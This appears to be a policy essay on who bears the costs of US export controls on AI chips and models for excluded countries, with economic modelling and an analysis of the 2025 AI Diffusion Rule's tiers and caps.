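# Who should bear the costs when AI safety restrictions fall on countries that did not create the risk

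## The restrictions, the countries they exclude and the question of fairness

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, and a handful of companies use very large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Since 2022 the United States has limited who abroad may obtain these chips, and for a time in 2026 it also limited who could use two of the finished models. These restrictions are unilateral, meaning that one state imposes them without the agreement of those they affect. US officials defend them mostly as national security measures, and partly as a way to prevent catastrophes that advanced AI might cause or help someone cause. Some of the cost falls on excluded countries, whose governments, firms or residents lose some or all access. Many of these countries have built no dangerous system and had no say in the decision. Who should bear that cost is a question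 of distributive justice, similar to the older dispute over who should pay for cutting carbon emissions.

### Where a government can cut access

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes months on a large cluster of chips, whose processing power is usually called compute. A government that wants to stop certain countries or people from getting such models, or the means of making them, can restrict four things: the chips, remote use of the chips, the trained model's weights, and access to the running model.

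Chips are physical goods, so a government can stop them as it does missile parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most export rules, sets its limits on chips in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest category begins at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 for chips with a high enough performance density, according to the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

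Someone who cannot buy chips can still rent time on them in another company's data centre. For years US law did not restrict this. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau concluded that supplying computing capacity over the cloud fell outside the export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time in a third country on chips it could not import.

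Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they account for most of a trained model's value. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer. A stolen copy can also be sent anywhere instantly, so the Bureau rated the risk of diversion (controlled goods passing to a barred buyer) higher for weights than for chips. The Bureau chose not to control "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights.

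Most users send requests through an app or a programming interface to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. They never hold the model's weights, so the provider can cut off their access immediately.

How much an excluded country loses depends on which of these routes stay open. A country short of chips can rent them abroad. If it cannot rent them, it can pay to use a finished model, and if it cannot do that either, it can run an open-weight model on whatever hardware it has. The Bureau cited one of these alternatives in January 2025, when it defended limits on chips and weights partly by pointing out that people everywhere could still use even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department cut this form of access.

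### Export licences and foreign-made chips

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or transfer. Most ordinary commercial products don't need one. Whether a licence is required depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, according to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion agency. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, because the exporter can apply for permission. Officials then decide under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. Two countries subject to a licence requirement can therefore be in very different positions. A buyer facing a presumption of approval loses some time and certainty, while one facing a presumption of denial should expect to receive nothing.

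The International Trade Administration warns American firms that passing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing requirements beyond goods and know-how of American origin to some items made abroad, including the most advanced AI chips, which come mainly from factories in Taiwan. Under one version, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It can also be covered if it comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that has a major component which is. The Bureau defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Chip factories everywhere depend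 on American tools and software at some step, so the test catches nearly every advanced chip. A Taiwanese manufacturer therefore needs US permission to ship a chip to any destination or buyer the rules cover, even if the chip never enters the United States.

Versions of the rule go back to 1959, but for decades it mainly covered military items and satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the Bureau expanded it in 2020 to cover any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Later extensions covered advanced AI chips in general, and in January 2025 the Bureau applied these to destinations worldwide.

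### The measures since 2022 and the grounds for them

The current controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the restrictions on the grounds that China used such chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The danger of an AI system going wrong was not among the grounds. A year later the Bureau extended the chip controls to other countries of concern.

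The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far broader. It required a licence for exports of advanced chips worldwide, made exceptions for close allies, and capped exports to the roughly 150 middle-tier countries that were neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo. It also controlled exports of the weights of the strongest closed models for the first time. The Bureau gave more reasons this time: AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, and the United States needed to keep its technological lead. It also said that a staged spread would allow a fuller understanding of each generation of models and "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. This is the clearest statement of a safety purpose in any of these measures. The White House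 put more weight on economic strength when it presented the rule, and wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Bureau approved sales to China of two chips, one from Nvidia and one from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, and that in December the president announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a 25% payment. These sales show the government trading access for revenue, and a payment does not make a chip any less useful for weapons design. They do not prove that the security grounds were a pretext, however, since officials may honestly have judged these particular chips tolerable.

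On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing one model's safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also cites reports of a bypass, which exposed the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Of all the measures, this one came closest to what people ordinarily mean by AI safety, and its published reasons were the least detailed.

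The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence for any destination if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold, or fewer if the chips are more powerful. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, because of the risk of diversion. It removed the control on model weights and most of the Diffusion Rule, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)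 gives the rule's purpose as stopping buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

Most of the official case for the restrictions concerns rivals and their armies. Preventing catastrophe is also part of it, most strongly in January 2025 and arguably still in June 2026. This mix of purposes matters a good deal for fairness. If a restriction makes an engineered pandemic less likely, people in Brazil are safer too, and a US official could defend the burden on them by pointing to their own interests. That defence is not available for a restriction that preserves an American commercial lead. A single licence requirement can do both, and the official documents do not show how much of the burden comes from each purpose.

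### Why one state can do this

Few governments could impose anything comparable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that staying at the frontier costs between two and three and a half times as much each year as it did the year before. The price therefore keeps rising while a country that starts late saves up to enter.

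*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. A buyer refused by one of these companies may therefore have no other supplier. Not all of them are American, and the United States had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to align controls on chipmaking machines. But the US foreign direct product rule also lets it restrict sales by many foreign suppliers, and the rule is hard for them to avoid because they depend on US technology.

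The US controls models less tightly than chips. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models, which any country with adequate hardware can run. This helps excluded countries but does not make them independent. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier," and Beijing, which has export controls of its own, could restrict later releases.

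### The question and its parts

Suppose a Brazilian university orders a large cluster of advanced chips for medical research, and the US government delays the export licence for a year, then refuses it. Has anyone wronged Brazil, and does anyone owe it anything?

The restrictions plausibly impose a cost on excluded countries, since the Bureau itself wrote that the world could not realise the full benefits of advanced AI unless approved organisations abroad could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves. But Brazil may also benefit. If the restriction lowers the chance of a global disaster, the net burden on Brazilians is the cost minus the value to them of that lower risk. This burden could be large, small or even negative, and the number of chips refused is not enough to determine it.

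Even a large net burden need not be a harm. On most views, a baker who declines to sell someone bread merely fails to benefit him, and the US government could say the same of its restriction on exports to Brazil. Whether this is right depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare Brazil's position when we ask if the restriction has made it worse off. The foreign direct product rule makes the comparison with the baker awkward, because it also covers some goods that foreign companies make using US technology. When the willing seller is Taiwanese, the United States looks more like a third party blocking a sale than a seller declining to make one.

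The companies that train frontier models, and the states that host and encourage them, are much more obvious sources of AI risk than Brazil is. If polluters should pay for pollution, AI developers may bear a responsibility for AI risk similar to that of large emitters for climate change. The analogy is imperfect because emitters have already changed the climate, while the worst harms feared from AI have not happened and may never happen.

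Knowing who caused the risk does not settle who should pay. The costs could fall on those who contributed to the problem, those most able to pay, or those who benefit from the restriction, and these may be different parties. A restriction can also be entirely justified and still require compensation, just as a city may be right to demolish a house to stop a fire and yet owe the owner something.

Besides compensation, another remedy is benefit-sharing, which gives others part of the gains from a technology whether or not they suffered a particular loss. Belfield sketches an arrangement that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation regime. An international agency would check that states regulate frontier AI safely and would also promote access and benefit-sharing, and only states that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Brazil might accept limits under this arrangement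 that it has good reason to resent when the United States imposes them alone. It is less clear whether Brazil would accept them if the United States shared the gains but still decided by itself who gets the chips.

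## What counts as a cost to an excluded country

The cost to an excluded country is the difference between what it has under the restriction and what it would have had without it. Suppose the Brazilian university never gets its chips. If it can rent a cluster instead, the price of the chips overstates Brazil's loss. The price could also understate the loss, because a local firm that was planning a data centre may drop the idea after seeing the university's application fail, and that decision will not appear in any licensing record. The cost has at least five parts, and a restriction can impose some of them without the others.

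### Five kinds of cost

A restriction imposes a development cost when it stops a country from building its own industry for training or hosting AI models. For most countries the loss from training is probably small, because they could not have trained a frontier model anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that only a few countries have the computing power, energy supply and talent to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars. A hosting industry is a more realistic loss. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, and such a plan needs imported chips.

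An access cost arises when people and firms get AI models later, at a higher price or in a weaker version than they otherwise would. A country can avoid this cost without any data centres if it can use the best models over the internet, and having many data centres does not protect it from losing those models overnight. Open-weight models limit this cost. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the best of them are close to the best closed models and match them on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. The paper also reports that some US firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. But the open-weight model Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, had no clear economic advantage over its competitors once the comparison allowed for its speed and the amount of text it generated.

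Access costs also shrink with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country shut out of this year's best model can therefore expect an equally good one fairly soon, and its access cost is the value of what it misses in the meantime. If the restriction stays in place, the country bears this cost again with each new generation of models.

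Uncertainty about future access is a cost even when access has not been denied. A hospital group with full access to an American model may still decide against rebuilding its diagnostic work around it, because the US government could withdraw permission within days and the hospital's contract would probably offer no remedy. A lenient policy that officials change without warning could deter more of this investment than a strict one with published criteria. Some governments make concessions to reduce the uncertainty. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework to build a very large AI campus, a concession that is hard to value in dollars.

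A country bears a defence cost if attackers use AI against it and its defenders lack comparable tools. Woodward and Rogoyski take this cost seriously because attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts on closed ones, regardless of export rules. Attacks are also cheap. In tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026, a model's full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65.

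Defenders who had only open-weight models in mid-2026 were at a disadvantage. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model, attempt a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, whereas the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The test measured attack, but finding a vulnerability takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or patch it. Still, most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a country can fix without a frontier model. The restriction could even make the excluded country safer on balance if it keeps a dangerous model from criminals who would have used it against that country.

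Finally, a government that no longer trusts its supplier may pay to duplicate a service that already exists. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on satellite navigation, partly because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. Substitutes for AI services need not be so expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight or licensed models on domestic infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt a model to its own language for a few million. The European Union, however, is aiming for €200 billion of AI investment. Only part of such spending counts as a cost of restrictions, since governments also want AI industries for economic reasons.

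Estimates of these costs can count the same loss twice. If a country spends $100 million on a domestic service that fully replaces a foreign one, it has lost $100 million, and we should not add the value of the foreign service. If the replacement is worse, we should add only the shortfall.

### What the economic models measure

Economists have modelled something close to the access cost, namely what countries stand to lose by adopting AI slowly or not at all. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a working paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimated how much AI will add to real income per head over ten years in the OECD and G20 economies. They began with experiments in which AI helped people do particular tasks, and took 30% as the typical gain in performance. For each industry in each country they then calculated:

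productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI

They fed the results into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 industries, in which cheaper production in one country changes prices and sales in the others.

In the central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person. Over ten years, that compounds to about 1% more income at the bottom of the range and nearly 10% at the top. If adoption is slow, the range is 0.03 to 0.4 points. Mexico and Colombia do poorly in every scenario and the United States does well, mostly because American firms adopt AI faster.

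Filippucci and colleagues also simulated one country at a time going without AI while all the others adopted it. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year. It could buy cheaper imports, but its own producers lost sales to more productive rivals, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled access to AI explicitly in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. In their model, a region's productivity gain depends on how many of its jobs AI can affect, how well prepared it is in skills, infrastructure and regulation, and an access factor that is normally 1. To represent possible export restrictions, they ran a scenario with this factor lowered to 0.5 for low-income countries and for all emerging economies except China. With full access and optimistic assumptions about productivity,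 AI raised GDP in these regions by roughly 2 to 3% after ten years. Limited access reduced this gain by about one percentage point on average. Emerging economies lost more than low-income ones because they could have made better use of the technology.

In *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026) modelled a world that splits into rival blocs. In their model, the cost of holding foreign assets rises with the political distance between countries, which makes AI equipment harder to finance. At roughly the current level of tension, the average loss was 0.42 to 1.02% of lifetime consumption, depending on how easily AI replaces labour. About 38% of this loss came from AI. Countries behind in AI lost far more than the leaders, but "connector" countries such as Mexico, which are on tolerable terms with both blocs, gained around half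 a percent by channelling investment between them.

None of these figures measures the cost of a restriction. Filippucci and colleagues assume that the technology is available everywhere, and leave out both the supply of AI and the trade in chips. Many of their slow adopters are slow because they lack skills and digital infrastructure, which lifting export controls would not provide. They also model a country that has no AI for a decade, whereas a country facing a licence requirement can usually get AI of some kind. In the IMF model, the halving of access is an assumption, not an estimate. Since the model's productivity gain is proportional to access, a rule that removed a tenth of access would cost something like 0.2 percentage points of GDP instead of one. Toledo and Montes-Rojas model obstacles to investment, which export rules might worsen but which have many other causes.

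The models in these papers also leave out the defence cost. The estimates of which tasks AI can help with are based on the language models of 2023. Language models have improved so much since then that the gains from AI, and the losses from going without it, are probably larger than these papers suggest.

### Net burden

To put numbers on the net burden N, let C be the cost of the restriction to the country, ΔP the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, and L the country's loss if the catastrophe happens. With all three covering the same period:

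N = C − ΔP × L

A negative N means that the country gains on balance.

This example uses invented numbers. A small country with a GDP of $500 billion loses $1.5 billion because of a restriction that lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The country values the loss from such a catastrophe at ten times its GDP, or $5 trillion. The lower risk is therefore worth $5 trillion ÷ 2,000 = $2.5 billion to the country, and its net gain is $1 billion. The restricting state has a GDP of $30 trillion, loses $5 billion, and also values the loss from a catastrophe at ten times its GDP. The table adds a less effective restriction, which costs the same but reduces the risk by only a tenth as much.

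| Party | Fall in probability (percentage points) | Value of the fall | Cost | Net burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country | 0.05 | $2.5bn | $1.5bn | −$1bn |
| Restricting state | 0.05 | $150bn | $5bn | −$145bn |
| Small country | 0.005 | $0.25bn | $1.5bn | +$1.25bn |
| Restricting state | 0.005 | $15bn | $5bn | −$10bn |

Both the small country and the restricting state gain from the effective restriction, but the cost takes 60% of the small country's benefit and about 3% of the restricting state's. The shares differ because the cost is 0.3% of the small country's GDP and less than 0.02% of the restricting state's.

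With the less effective restriction, the small country loses $1.25 billion while the restricting state still gains $10 billion. The small country breaks even if the probability falls by 0.03 percentage points, and the restricting state breaks even if it falls by about 0.0017 percentage points. If the fall is between these two figures, the restricting state gains and the small country, which has no say in the decision, loses.

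A great deal therefore depends on ΔP, which is very hard to estimate, and the state with the best information about it is usually the one that wants the restriction. ΔP is also easy to overestimate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, and it cites evidence that smugglers already move AI chips. To the extent that this happens, the risk falls by less than planned, and law-abiding users in the excluded country still bear the cost.

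### Can a catastrophe have a price?

The example also depends on L. Published values differ, and one may doubt that any number belongs there. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. A catastrophe that killed everyone would then cost over 100 times GDP, and one that killed a little under a tenth of the population would cost the ten times GDP used in the example. If L is 100 times GDP, the small country gains $1 billion even from the less effective restriction.

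The legal scholar Richard Posner used a much lower value, $50,000 per life, for disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. He reasoned that people's willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that a life is not worth less because it is less likely to end, and uses a standard $5 million instead. At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner with realistic risk aversion would give up almost all consumption to avoid human extinction, and at least 10% of it every year even on very low estimates of the risk.

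A more fundamental objection is that no sum of money is equivalent to the end of a people, which would make L either infinite or meaningless. If L is infinite, any reduction in risk justifies any cost, and a government could impoverish its neighbours to lower the danger by one part in a trillion. Few people would accept that. If L is meaningless, nobody can say whether the small country has gained or lost, including the restricting state. That state can then no longer answer the small country's complaint with its best argument, that the restriction protects everyone.

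We can use the formula without choosing L in advance. Dividing C by ΔP gives the value of L at which the small country breaks even, which is $3 trillion (six times its GDP) for the effective restriction and $30 trillion (sixty times its GDP) for the less effective one. We can compare these figures with what governments do in other emergencies. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, which implies a value of at least 13 times GDP for avoiding the death of everyone. If the feared catastrophe is extinction, the small country should by this standard welcome the effective restriction and object to the other. At $10 million a life, it should accept both. These are American standards, however, and the small country's citizens may reasonably weigh the danger differently.

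## What the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal did to middle-tier countries

The AI Diffusion Rule set a numerical limit on how much computing power each middle-tier country could buy, which should have made its cost easier to estimate than that of most restrictions, had the US government enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, but announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it. Any cost to middle-tier countries therefore came from what companies, lenders and governments expected during those four months.

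### Three tiers and three ways to buy chips

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies from these countries could bring advanced chips into any of them without a numerical limit. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and the Bureau would presume denial of any application to supply them. Every other country was in the middle. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

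The limits also applied to a company's operations abroad, because its tier depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered. A Polish cloud company could not avoid them by building data centers in Germany.

A buyer in a middle-tier country had three ways to get chips. The simplest was a small order, which needed no licence. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let each buyer import up to 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) this way per calendar year. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) converts such figures into numbers of H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard for AI work. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,978.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831 TPP, so the exemption covered about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year.

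A larger order needed a licence and counted towards the country cap of 790,000,000 TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 H100s

This cap covered 2025 to 2027 combined. The Bureau would presume approval until a country reached the cap and refuse applications after that. Small orders and chips exported before 2025 would not count toward it. The White House (2025) said a government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States.

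The remaining way to obtain chips was through a company that the Bureau had approved in advance. A company from the middle tier could apply for approval in one country at a time. Its allowance there would grow each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The 2027 allowance was more than six times the country cap and did not count towards it. In return, the company had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, meet American security standards and report its customers to the Bureau. Four US departments would review the application, and the applicant's government would normally also need an arrangement with the United States.

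A company from a top-tier country could get a single approval for data centres in many countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

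Three or four large American cloud companies could thus have installed several times the cap of 49,900 chips in a country, and local people could have rented them. The cap limited only how much computing power others could own without special approval. Brookings objected that Washington would create an artificial scarcity of chips and then "anoint a small set of U.S. companies" to hand them out.

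The rule would also have made it very hard for a company in a middle-tier country to train a frontier model or hold the weights of a closed one. People in these countries could still have used such models remotely, so the rule would mostly have limited their ability to develop AI, with little effect on their access to it.

### A fixed limit and faster chips

The cap was set in TPP, so it would allow fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Patel and colleagues calculate that it equaled only 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, due in late 2025, which implies about 60,000 TPP per chip. The table applies the same conversion to the other allowances.

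| Allowance | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap with a US agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Approved middle-tier company, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | 84,400 |

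When Nvidia released a better chip, the rule would have allowed a country fewer chips but no less computing power. By the rule's measure, 13,166 GB300s can do as much calculation as 49,900 H100s. Better algorithms would even have let the country do more each year with the same computing power. But it would have fallen behind countries that could keep buying chips. Harithas cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, and he describes the rule's objective as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier.

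This probably matters little to a hospital that wants to use AI to read X-rays, but it matters a good deal to a company that hopes to compete with the best models, since its rivals' resources would grow while its own stayed fixed. The Bureau said it would review the allocations for later years but gave no figures, so an investor planning a ten-year project could not know what the allocation would be after the third year.

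### Which countries the cap would have bound

Poland was far below its cap of 50,000 advanced chips. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw institute for foreign affairs, estimated that the country had about 5,000, mainly in universities and research centres. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, so Poland still had its whole allowance. PISM expected only minor consequences in the short term. It worried more that, in the long term, 50,000 chips would not be enough for a private Polish company to build a leading model, and that the country might have to import the most advanced models. The German research institute MERICS also judged the European quotas high enough to make little difference.

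Switzerland is harder to assess. Harithas attributes its place in the middle tier to its neutrality and does not list it among the countries whose data-centre plans were most at risk. The omission suggests that Switzerland would not have reached the cap soon, but this is weak evidence without a count of the chips in the country.

Malaysia had much more to lose. Harithas cites projections that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the most advanced AI chips. The 13,166 chips allowed under the cap would have needed only about 24 megawatts, assuming Nvidia GB300s in racks of 72 and the 130 kilowatts per rack that Harithas gives for such equipment. The rest of the AI capacity would have depended on approved companies, which the location limits also restricted. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion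 in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company over the 7% limit.

India had about 3,000 megawatts of data center capacity planned. American cloud companies were behind much of it, which gave it some protection from the rule. The Indian conglomerate Reliance also wanted to build a 3,000-megawatt campus. Even as an approved company with the full 2027 allowance, Reliance could have installed only about 84,400 GB300s, which would use roughly 150 megawatts. Few companies could fill a campus of that size by 2027 under any rules, so the rule would not have caused all of the shortfall. Brazil was in a similar position. One company there had proposed a 4,750-megawatt "AI City" costing more than $90 billion, but still needed financing.

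Whether the rule left the Gulf states better or worse off depends on the baseline. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any controlled chip since 2023, so the rule's exemption for small orders and its published quota made their position easier. Compared with no restrictions, the United Arab Emirates would still have lost. It had only about 400 megawatts of capacity planned for the near term, but its leading AI company, G42, was planning some 5,000 megawatts across the Middle East in the longer run.

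Only four middle-tier countries had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centres planned, compared with nine of the 18 top-tier partners. Most of the other middle-tier countries would probably not have come close to the cap by 2027. But Patel and colleagues note that a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing around a billion dollars, could use up a country's entire allowance.

Harithas objects to judging the rule by how few countries it would have affected. He argues that telling a country it was never going to win is quite different from telling it "you are not allowed to try." He is right that a country can resent a limit it would never reach. The limit could also have made lenders hesitate to back young companies that the law would stop from growing. But most of the 150 countries would have been harmed much less than their number suggests.

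### The reception in Europe and Washington

The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. The 17 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that had joined since 2004. Some of them, such as Poland and the Baltic states, were among the most loyal supporters of US security policy. The division also gave companies a reason to favour some parts of the single market over others. MERICS gave the example of a cloud provider with Austrian customers, which might put its data centre in Germany to avoid the licence requirement. Austrians could still have used the service, but the jobs and tax revenue would have gone to Germany.

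According to PISM, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern on the day the rule was published and argued that selling chips to the entire EU was in America's own interest. PISM recommended that Poland and the other EU members in the middle tier work together to move into the top tier. This would have solved the problem for those members but not for middle-tier countries outside the EU, such as Malaysia.

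In its official entry for the rule, BIS (2025) counts 67 comments in the public docket. The count does not distinguish governments from companies, so it is weak evidence of how many middle-tier governments formally objected.

CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, endorsed the rule's core aims in April but acknowledged "substantial concern among international partners". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that other defenders argued the location limits merely reflected where AI chips already were, since well over half were in the United States. That is a fair answer to the charge that the rule would cause immediate disruption, but it doesn't address the harm to countries whose plans depended on that distribution changing.

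By May the Bureau was making the diplomatic complaint itself. It criticized the rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The Bureau's other reasons were about American interests. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to maintain US dominance in AI. It did not say that the United States owed the middle-tier countries anything for the four months between the rule's publication and its withdrawal.

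### What four months of expectation cost

Companies had reasons to change their plans before May 2025. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau said it would count exports from 1 January 2025 against each country's cap, although companies did not have to comply until May. Patel and colleagues point out that if a company kept buying chips while it waited for approval and the Bureau then rejected its application, it might already have exceeded its allowance.

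Delay is expensive for data centre owners because they borrow heavily and count on tenants moving in quickly. Harithas expected that operators without approval would lease their buildings to American cloud companies rather than leave them empty. He also expected some projects to move to the top tier, with Australia gaining most. Patel and colleagues thought that the total number of chips sold might hardly change. If they were right, much of what the middle tier lost would have gone to the top tier, and worldwide investment totals would not show the shift.

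These were all forecasts from the first weeks after publication. There is no good evidence that any company cancelled, delayed or moved a project because of the rule in those four months, or resumed one because of its withdrawal. Some may have done so without it becoming public, since companies rarely announce data centres they decide not to build. Some buyers may also have bought earlier, for example in February, because they feared a restriction in May.

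Malaysia's later figures at least rule out large-scale, lasting damage. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the sector's total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. But AI spending was rising almost everywhere, so these figures do not show how much of the boom was due to the rule's withdrawal. Approved projects also do not always get built.

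The best evidence that expecting a restriction can do harm on its own comes from a later case. On 13 November 2026, two days before the Bureau released its new rule on remote access, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had halted, according to banking executives. An investigation into chip smuggling was already under way, and bankers could see that controls might follow. The executives' estimate is rough, and the halt may be temporary. Still, it suggests that the Diffusion Rule could have done damage in the spring of 2025 without anyone enforcing it.

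### Did countries turn to Chinese suppliers?

Critics of the Diffusion Rule predicted that middle-tier countries would buy from China what the United States would not sell them. Patel and colleagues said this was wrong, and the figures in early 2025 supported them. Harithas reports that Huawei's most advanced AI chip performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. Huawei was forecast to have made a total of 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies were expected to have installed 14.3 million in the United States alone. China was likely to keep most of its own supply. Rhodium Group found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but none yet had the hardware to run AI applications.

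Harithas thought an immediate switch was unlikely. He expected middle-tier countries to move away from the United States gradually, perhaps by building a modest set of their own AI technologies and relying more on open models, with China as their main supplier.

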